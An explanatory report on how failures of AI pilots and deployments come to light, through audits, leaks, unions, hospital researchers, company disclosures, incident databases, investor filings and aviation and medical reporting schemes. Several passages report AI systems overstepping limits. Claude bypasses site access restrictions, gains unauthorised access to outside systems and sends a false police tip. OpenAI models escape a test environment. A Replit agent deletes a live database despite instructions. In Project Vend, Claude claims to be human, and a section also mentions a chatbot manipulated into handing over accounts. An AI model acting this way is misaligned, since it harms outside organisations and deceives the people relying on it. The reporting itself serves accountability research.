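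The audit dealt with contracts and procurement, so another hospital could use it to avoid a procurement scandal but not to judge whether Watson had given sound advice about leukaemia. Most of the agreements had not gone through competitive bidding, according to a press account on MacSurfer. Lynda Chin, who led the project and set up the contracts, moved to another post in 2015, more than a year before the findings reached the press.

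McDonald's began testing automated drive-through ordering with IBM in October 2021, in about 100 restaurants. It wanted to find out whether the system could simplify the crew's work and speed up service, according to The Washington Times (2024). In June 2024, a senior executive told franchisees by email that the test was ending. The trade publication Restaurant Business obtained the email and reported the news first, and McDonald's then confirmed it, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM*. The company could hardly have kept the decision private, because it planned to switch the system off by July 26 and had to warn the restaurants that used it.

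The email, which Fortune (2024) quoted, mentioned "successes to date" and a wish to explore voice ordering more broadly. McDonald's declined to comment on the system's accuracy, while IBM described its technology as fast and accurate, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. Most of the public detail about errors came from customers. In one TikTok video, the system added more than 20 extra boxes of chicken nuggets to an order. Videos like this prove that errors happened, but they don't show how often. If each of the 100 restaurants took 500 orders a day, a system that got 99% right would get 500 wrong every day.

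Popeyes UK had launched its own AI drive-through a month earlier, after a pilot that the company described as 97% accurate, according to the NZ Herald. The public therefore has an accuracy figure for the successful pilot but not for the one that ended. IBM said at the time that it was in discussions and pilots with several other chains, which would have had the most use for the missing figure.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's problems with a voice bot became public through a dispute over job cuts. In July 2025, the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because the new bot was handling calls to its inquiry line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The union replied that calls were rising and took the case to the workplace relations tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer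 service roles*. In August, the bank reversed the 45 cuts. The union disclosed the decision, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, and called it a "major win".

The bank apologised to the staff. In HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, a spokesperson said that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". This admits an error but could describe several different problems. The bot may have misunderstood callers and passed them on to staff, or it may have worked as promised while demand grew for other reasons. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week and customers made 3,000 more, the bank and the union would both have been right about the numbers. Withdrawing the job cuts did not necessarily mean withdrawing the bot, so another bank considering a similar system can't tell whether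 the technology failed.

In all three cases, outsiders learned that a plan had been dropped or reversed but not how well the technology had worked. The British freedom of information requests about shelved welfare prototypes were more informative, since they at least revealed problems with reliability and testing.

### Hospital researchers check a supplier's figures

Epic's medical records software includes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it, so it was a deployed product rather than a pilot.

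The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

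The model also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and frequently raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so the model must have missed more than 1,600 cases, though doctors did not necessarily miss them too.

Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Wong and colleagues also left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened. Such late warnings make the model look accurate but are of little use, because treatment has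 already begun. Both sets of figures could therefore be calculated correctly, but the study's are closer to what a hospital needs to know.

This case produced far more technical detail than the three cancellations because the researchers worked at a hospital that had the model, could compare its scores with what happened to patients, and were expected to publish as part of their job. Even so, the study didn't come out until June 2021, though the patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019. A hospital without academics on its staff could have used the same model for years without making this comparison, and one whose contract banned publishing performance data might have made it without releasing the result.

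### Accounts that leave out the name

An organisation that won't discuss a failure publicly may not object if someone else tells the story without naming the organisation. *Question the hype*, an article from the University of Queensland Business School, describes an airline that wanted to speed up boarding. Its data scientists put cameras in the passenger bridge and used AI to estimate the volume of each carry-on bag, so staff would know when the overhead bins were about to fill. Normally, flight attendants judge this by eye and tell colleagues at the door to start sending bags to the hold.

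The model worked, but boarding took about as long as before. The airline had spent $1 million and shelved the tool because the results did not justify the cost. In a few sentences, the article explains this outcome better than McDonald's or Commonwealth Bank explained theirs in anything they released.

The same article describes a lender that hired outside consultants to build a model to predict home loan defaults. Early tests suggested it would improve profits. But the lender's actuaries already had working models and distrusted the new one, and the IT department's security procedures slowed the consultants' access to data. The project ended after the chief executive and the chief information officer, who had championed it, left the company. If the lender had announced only that it had dropped an AI model, outsiders might well have assumed the predictions were bad.

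Readers can't check either story. The article gives no date, supplier or accuracy figure for the airline's system, and another airline can't call to ask whether the cameras struggled with soft bags. Doug Gray, who told the story, has worked in data science for several airlines and wrote a book on failed projects with Evan Shellshear, so he could hear about such failures and had a reason to repeat them.

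Gray and Shellshear concluded that most failures came from strategy, process and people, and had nothing to do with how well the data science performed. They drew on academic papers, blog posts and podcasts, which only contain failures somebody was willing to describe. A team may find it easier to talk about difficult colleagues than about a model that gave dangerous answers.

### What AI laboratories publish about their own models

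When an AI laboratory pilots its own model, the laboratory is both provider and deployer, so no supplier contract prevents it from publishing the results. It also has all the records.

For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let its model Claude run a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from the evaluation company Andon Labs. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic published part of the instructions it had given the model. It also described the model's tools, which included web search, a way of taking notes and a channel for talking to customers, as Willison noted in *Project Vend*. Another company could use these details to set up a similar experiment.

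Anthropic introduced its first report by stressing how close the shop had come to success. Six months later, in its second *Project Vend* report (2025), Anthropic wrote that the shopkeeper "did not do particularly well" and asked whether newer models could do better. An early failure is useful to a company in this position because the next model can improve on it. The stakes were also low, since Anthropic bore the losses and the customers were mostly enjoying themselves.

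Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, such as submitting sensitive forms and working around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It named none of the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

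In one case, the affected organisation gave its own account. On July 18, a Claude model that was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they criticised the company for not telling them for months.

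CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported the police account while Anthropic was still planning to publish its report. Once a company notifies the people affected, it no longer controls when the story comes out or how much detail it contains. This gives the company a reason to publish soon after notifying them, but it may also make a company slower to notify anyone.

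Anthropic had disclosed more serious incidents earlier that year. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, according to Fortune (2026), and it found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the omission only while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

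These incidents count against the prediction that organisations volunteer only mild failures. The prediction may still hold for failures that no outside organisation could reveal, since each of these incidents affected one that could have gone public itself. The incidents also show that a company willing to disclose its failures may not know about all of them. Anthropic keeps detailed logs, yet it did not notice the January incident until August. A hospital or bank with patchier records of its AI tools would probably miss more.

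### OpenAI's failure rates

Each of these accounts describes one or a few failures. In November 2026, OpenAI published a rarer kind of account, *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives the share of tasks in the company's own research that its coding agents could and could not do. Coding agents are AI systems that work through programming tasks by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates.

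| Tasks handed to agents | Period | Completed without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August 1 – October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August 1 – October 18 | 25% |

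The denominator here is all the tasks that researchers gave to agents, successful or not, so readers can see that in October agents needed help with, or did not finish, more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Most company announcements about AI don't include a comparable denominator.

The estimates depend on which tasks researchers chose to give agents, and OpenAI warned that the mix may have changed between March and October. Suppose agents complete 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones. If half the tasks are routine, the overall rate is 50%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and make 70% of the tasks routine, the overall rate rises to 62% even though the agents have not improved.

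A task that an agent did not complete alone may still have succeeded, since a researcher may have made one correction and then used the result. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarized the 25% success rate by saying that agents "fail 75%" of such coding tasks. A company that publishes all its rates has to expect headlines about the worst one, which gives its more cautious competitors a reason to publish only their best.

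OpenAI also had something to gain, because it disclosed the failures in a report showing that its success rate on the shorter tasks had doubled in seven months. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" and argued that the public needs to understand how AI is speeding up research inside the laboratories. OpenAI could sincerely have wanted both to inform the public and to show its progress. Its openness will face a harder test if the rates stall or fall. OpenAI gave no date for its next update, so a long silence wouldn't tell outsiders much.

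### Comparing the routes

| Case | Who made it public | When | What outsiders learned about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson at MD Anderson | University audit, then the press | More than a year after the project leader left | Overspending and procurement faults, nothing on medical performance |
| McDonald's and IBM | Trade press, from a leaked email | About six weeks before the shut-off date | Almost nothing, apart from customers' videos |
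| Commonwealth Bank | Union | About a month after the bank announced the cuts | The bank misjudged its staffing needs |
| Epic sepsis model | Hospital researchers | At least a year and a half after the hospital stays | Accuracy, missed cases and a dispute over definitions |
| Unnamed airline | Data scientist, through a business school | Unknown | The tool worked but did not speed up boarding |
| Project Vend | Anthropic | Within months | Set-up, part of the instructions and examples of errors |
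| False tip to Philadelphia police | Police and Anthropic | 83 days after the tip | The task that led to it, and that the tip went no further |
| OpenAI's research agents | OpenAI | A month after the period measured | Success rates by type of task |

The most technically detailed accounts mostly came from people and companies that benefited from providing the detail. Hospital researchers build careers on careful measurements, and Anthropic and OpenAI could present their failures as research or as a baseline for progress. McDonald's, which had no such reason to publish an accuracy figure, did not publish one.

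A motive to publicize a failure is not enough without access to the records. The Commonwealth Bank union had a strong motive to show that the voice bot was failing, but the bot's records belonged to the bank. The Texas auditors had access to MD Anderson's documents, but their job was to check the contracts. Anthropic had both access and a general policy of openness, yet held back details of the website cases. Its reasons were good, but a merely embarrassed company could give the same ones, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference.

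The eight cases were picked to illustrate different routes to publicity, so they can't establish a pattern, and someone else could pick eight that fit less well. They are more useful for working out which failures would stay hidden. The audit became public because MD Anderson is part of a public university. The McDonald's email leaked after the company sent it to franchisees, a union got involved because of the job cuts, and Michigan had researchers who could test the sepsis model. None of these routes would expose a failed pilot at an insurer that tries a claims tool on one team for three months, cuts no jobs and quietly lets the licence lapse.

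## AI incident databases and company filings

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports, so a claims tool that an insurer quietly abandoned would almost certainly be missing from them also. Filings to financial regulators are another public record of AI risks. Listed companies in the United States must use these filings to warn investors of serious risks, and can be legally liable for misleading statements.

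### How the databases collect entries

Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which ones describe an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they come across, though some also run searches. The database held 1,460 incidents, up from just over 750 in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

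The AIAAIC Repository, which supplied Chappidi and Singh's public cases, began in June 2019 as a private project to understand AI's reputational risks, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*.

The OECD's monitor is largely automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

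Automation also introduces errors. In December 2025, the monitor listed an aircraft's safe automatic landing after a pressurisation failure as an AI incident. The machine-written explanation in OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) stretched the definition of an incident to include events in which AI prevented harm.

The monitor can also count one event several times, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and may record later coverage as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, three individual cases remained.

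### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a database. Suppose the insurer's claims tool rejected some valid claims during its pilot.

1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the harm. A customer may assume that the rejection was correct.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody has to recognise that AI was involved, which the rejection letter may not mention.
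3. **Recording.** Somebody has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Staff may correct a claim without noting why it went wrong.
4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach someone who will report it, such as a journalist or a regulator.
5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. A short article in a local newspaper may escape both volunteers and software.
6. **Scope.** The event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

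Differences in pass rates multiply across the filters. If half of one kind of event passes each of the six filters, 1 in 64 reaches the database. If 90% of another kind passes each filter, 53% reach it, so the second kind is 34 times as likely to appear. These rates are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

Sudden, dramatic events that are obviously connected to AI are the most likely to appear in incident databases, especially if they harm English-speaking consumers who complain publicly. Mengesha and colleagues give the examples of a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Bias cases that reach court have a moderate chance of appearing. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes is among the least likely to appear. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist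 covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

### Why a tool that merely fails is left out

A pilot can fail completely without producing an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors to check for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. Editors normally leave out routine downtime and errors that stay inside testing and have no consequences. A bank's fraud detector that misses most of the fraud in last year's transactions has failed its proof of concept, but it has cost nobody any money, so the editors would have no incident to record.

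By December 2022, a backlog of "issues" that did not qualify as incidents had built up in the database's review queue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explained that the definition of an incident was "eventy", meaning that a risk had to turn into an event to qualify.

Editors also usually exclude near misses in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed. They can record a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually don't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Atherton and McGregor count human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, so when a hospital pilot requires a pharmacist to check every medication list, editors could treat an error that the pharmacist catches as a safeguard working normally. The best-run pilots have the most safeguards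 of this kind, so their errors may be the least likely to qualify as near harms.

The OECD's hazard category is wider and could include a pilot that revealed dangerous errors before anyone was hurt, but only if a news outlet had reported on the pilot.

Even when a database includes an incident, the entry may not explain its cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that current databases rely on voluntary reporting and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. An investigator would need that material, along with activity logs and details of the agent's tools, to work out why the agent acted as it did.

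### Why more incidents can mean less danger

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. These factors can change in different directions, so one can raise the count while another lowers it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 4 million |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 |
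| Total harms | 100 | 200 |
| Share of harms recorded | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 20 |

Recorded incidents double even though each use has become half as dangerous. They would also double if use and danger stayed at their year 1 levels but journalists reported 20% of harms instead of 10%.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 self-driving car crashes involving injury or property damage in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, using reports that companies must file with the road safety regulator. They estimated that the cars' mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million between those years, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

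The 2025 mileage is uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from milestones published by Waymo, the largest operator. They used two estimates of Waymo's share of the total, 49% and 68%, and averaged the results. If Waymo's share was 68%, all operators together drove only about 137 million miles in 2025, and the rate was about 7.5 crashes per million miles, still lower than in 2024.

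### Separating harm from exposure

In one method, the analyst starts with a question in a fixed form: how many harmful events occur in a given period among a defined group with a defined exposure? The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. If harm grows more slowly than exposure, the harm rate has fallen.

Direct counts from an authoritative source are the best evidence. Without them, analysts combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. Incident databases give only a lower bound on total harm.

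The method compares periods without estimating the chance that a harm is reported. A source that misses 90% of harms in both years still shows the correct trend. The comparison doesn't work if reporting changes between the two years, for example because the press becomes more interested in AI.

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to US chatbot conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The estimated harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%, even though database entries increased sixfold. These estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which they extended to other companies'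 chatbots. Their simulation gave only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while the harm rate fell.

They decline to estimate when experts cannot agree, or when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. They also leave a case unclassified if they cannot distinguish a trend from no change. This happened with AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. Attackers do not announce that they use AI, failed attacks often go unreported, and no public source separates breaches by whether AI was involved.

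For failed company pilots, which no register lists, an analyst would also have to rely on expert guesses or decline to answer.

### What companies have to tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks. Under this standard, called financial materiality, a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. Under impact materiality, a company must also disclose risks to other people, even if those risks never cost the company anything. Rules that apply both standards use double materiality.

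Most failed pilots are too small to be financially material, so company filings leave them out. One airline learned something useful to other airlines when it spent $1 million on cameras to measure carry-on bags. But if its annual revenue was $10 billion, it lost only 0.01% of that, and few investors would care.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well filings cover known AI incidents. After screening the OECD's entries for actual harm and merging duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from the three databases. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident.

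Language models then sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk. For each incident, the team checked whether the company's filings had named that type of risk beforehand and whether its next regular filing did so. A separate filing that reported the incident itself also counted as disclosure afterwards. The team could make both comparisons for 1,901 incidents.

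| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024 involved Alphabet. Its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had disclosed when it warned in its filings that AI might produce harmful content. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after the incident.

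Companies had disclosed the type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures (errors, false information or attacks on the AI system) but only 2% of harms to society (disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the information people share, and concentration of power). Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies have reason to warn investors about harms they could be made to pay for, but nobody in particular can sue over a general decline in the quality of public information.

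Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58% of incidents in which they only provided the AI system, compared with 24% of those in which they only deployed it. A bank or retailer that tries out another company's AI is therefore less likely than the provider to have warned investors about the risk.

### How rarely companies reported the incident itself

A warning about a type of risk is much less informative than a report of an incident. Companies' filings reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). This fits disclosure theory's prediction that most known failures come to light through someone other than the organisation responsible.

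The figure covers only securities filings, so a company that described an incident only on its blog would not count. The sample also excludes private companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published some of their own failures. The databases linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

A company's own experience does not seem to be the main reason it adds warnings about AI. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 cases in which a company first disclosed a type of AI risk. Only 6% of these disclosures came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most of them (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Many companies probably added similar warnings because AI had become a standard topic for investors.

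In April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support chatbot to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. In its filing at the end of that month, Meta changed a statement that its AI efforts "may introduce" risks to say that they "have introduced" them. The revised passage did not mention the account takeovers, but these had begun less than two weeks earlier, so Meta may not yet have known about them.

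### How far to trust the match

Allmendinger and colleagues compared the language model's labels with those of a human coder on 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. Agreement was high, at 0.92 and 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a sample of 94 incidents that companies had supposedly covered in their filings, 89 of the matched passages described the kind of harm that occurred.

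Many of those passages were very general. For an incident in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up, the matching passage was a warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". An investor would have learned little from that, so the 50% of incidents that companies disclosed at some point is best read as an upper limit.

The disclosure gap between system failures and harms to society narrows, but remains, when risks are grouped into seven broad categories instead of 24 types. The share of harms to society that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stays at 33%. The broad categories are lenient, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers also counts as a warning about damage to public information.

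To check whether companies warned more about some risks than others, the team randomly reassigned risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance, companies would have disclosed 29% of harms to society in advance, but they actually disclosed 1%.

Other limits are harder to test. The incidents come from databases that favour large, English-speaking companies, and five companies account for 76% of the matched cases. The team also could not observe what each incident cost. A company that never mentioned a risk may have correctly judged the risk too small to matter to investors, so a missing warning does not show that the company broke the law.

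### Why open companies can look worse

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) focuses on AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or a command line. It collects 487 public records from 2022 to September 2026 and separates cases in which someone suffered a real consequence from demonstrations that harm was possible. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

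| How the case became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness or threat disclosed by a vendor or researcher | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records (38%), but that share does not measure the risk of using an agent. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 27% even though no agent had become safer.

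Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts "track who publishes". Companies with well-developed disclosure programmes appear more often, and one independent research site supplied the largest share of records. Suppose two companies each find 50 weaknesses in their agents, and one publishes 40 while the other publishes 5. The more open company will appear to have eight times as many problems. If customers choose vendors by such counts, every vendor has a reason to publish less. Kumar and colleagues therefore advise against using the registry to rank vendors or estimate failure rates. Atherton and McGregor also caution against using AI Incident Database counts to compare safety rates without a sound measure of exposure.

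The records are more useful for identifying what can go wrong, because even one well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 safety tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker, so none covered failures like the one reported at Replit.

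A company that plans to pilot a coding agent could use that case to design its own test, such as one that checks whether the agent follows a ban on changes when nobody is attacking it. The registry would not help the company choose between two suppliers, because a supplier with no entries may have a safe product, few customers, or customers who did not report their failures.

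## Reporting rules in aviation, medicine and AI

Most customers have no duty to report an AI failure, and few have any protection if they do. Some other fields require reports, protect the people who make them, or both. US flight crews can report mistakes in confidence, while companies must by law report drug trial results, self-driving car crashes and mine safety records.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

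In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own crews but had no system for warning other airlines' crews. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

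The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had already tried to collect such reports itself. Before 1968, many crews did not report near collisions because they feared punishment for breaking a rule, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). The FAA therefore granted immunity to everyone involved in any reported near collision.

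In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) describes how participants in an earlier reporting scheme came to believe that the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data. When the FAA launched a broader scheme in 1975, most aviation organisations opposed it. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish crews, to act as an "honest broker". Immunity had not been enough, because people also wanted to report to someone they trusted.

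### How NASA handles a report

Anyone can file a report. The form has a detachable strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and some reports go into a public database.

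The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) bars the agency from asking NASA for a report or using one to punish anybody. This protection doesn't cover reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

Someone who breaks a rule can also use the returned strip to avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The FAA waives these penalties if all of the following are true:

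- The violation was accidental.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The FAA can still record the violation if it hears of it from another source.

In the system's first years, one report protected everyone involved. In 1979, the FAA's head proposed ending the immunity because the agency believed it could not enforce its rules properly. Aviation groups objected, and the two sides compromised. The waiver now protects only people who file a report.

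### Whether the reports made flying safer

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it sends each alert to an organisation that can.

One alert in 2023 concerned an X painted on pavement at Los Angeles airport. The marking met the required standard, but the airport agreed to enlarge and move it so that crews would not mistake the area for one in use. After another alert that year, the FAA confirmed that two of its charts disagreed about a holding pattern and arranged a correction. NASA also credits the reports with contributing to larger changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting activities in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

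These examples show that reports led to repairs, but not how many accidents the repairs prevented. NASA calls that number "unknowable". Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same 50 years, and nobody can observe how the United States would have fared without the system. In a 1979 evaluation that Eisenbraun describes, aviation groups identified significant safety benefits, while the FAA's responses were largely negative. Both had a stake in the answer because they were arguing over immunity at the time.

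The reports also cannot show how often something goes wrong. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, but airlines flew far less in 2020 because of the pandemic. Crews also differ in how willing they are to report, and some file mainly to protect themselves. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends but considers them very useful for finding hazards.

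### Hospitals that missed half of the harm

In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospitals' own incident reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people (*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*).

A later study started with 299 harm events that reviewers had identified among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. The inspector general's office asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event and received information on 266. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that the hospitals had missed about half. The apparent improvement since 2012 may not reflect progress, because the later study also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance.

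The gaps had causes besides fear of punishment. In 46% of the missed cases, staff considered the event a known complication or side effect rather than harm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. In another 16%, the event did not meet the hospital's criteria for reporting, and several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death. Staff who consider an AI tool's errors normal for a new system would probably not report them either.

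Hospitals captured some patient harm events but reported few of them to anyone outside. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* tracked 94 of the captured events.

| Captured harm events | Number | Reported outside the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Federal or state rules required a report | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| No rule required a report | 79 | 7 (9%) |

Hospitals disclosed events more often when they had a duty to report them, but they still ignored that duty in two out of three cases. The duty covered very few of the events, and those may have been more serious, which could itself have made hospitals more likely to report them.

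Doctors' reports of drug side effects have even larger gaps. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared voluntary reports with the number of reactions found by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. Doctors who report a side effect are usually not admitting a mistake, so lack of time and doubt about the cause probably discourage reporting more than fear of blame does.

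### The duty to post trial results

Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of certain drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. This applies whether the results are good or bad, and even if the trial stops early.

Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) identified 13,327 trials that had ended between 2008 and August 2012 and that the law probably covered. Sponsors had posted results for 13.4% of them within a year and for 38.3% by September 2013.

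A regulation that took effect in January 2017 clarified which clinical trials had to report results. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) tracked 4,209 trials that were due to report under it. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of them, and on time for 40.9%. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone. In 2022, the HHS Office of Inspector General checked 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health that were due to report in 2019 and 2020, and found that about half had reported late or not at all.

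These figures suggest that a clear duty raises disclosure even without fines, though the two large studies selected trials differently. By comparison, Maru found that only 11% of 136 registered AI trials had posted results within three years. Most of those trials probably had no legal duty to post results, but they may also have had smaller budgets than the drug trials the law covers.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

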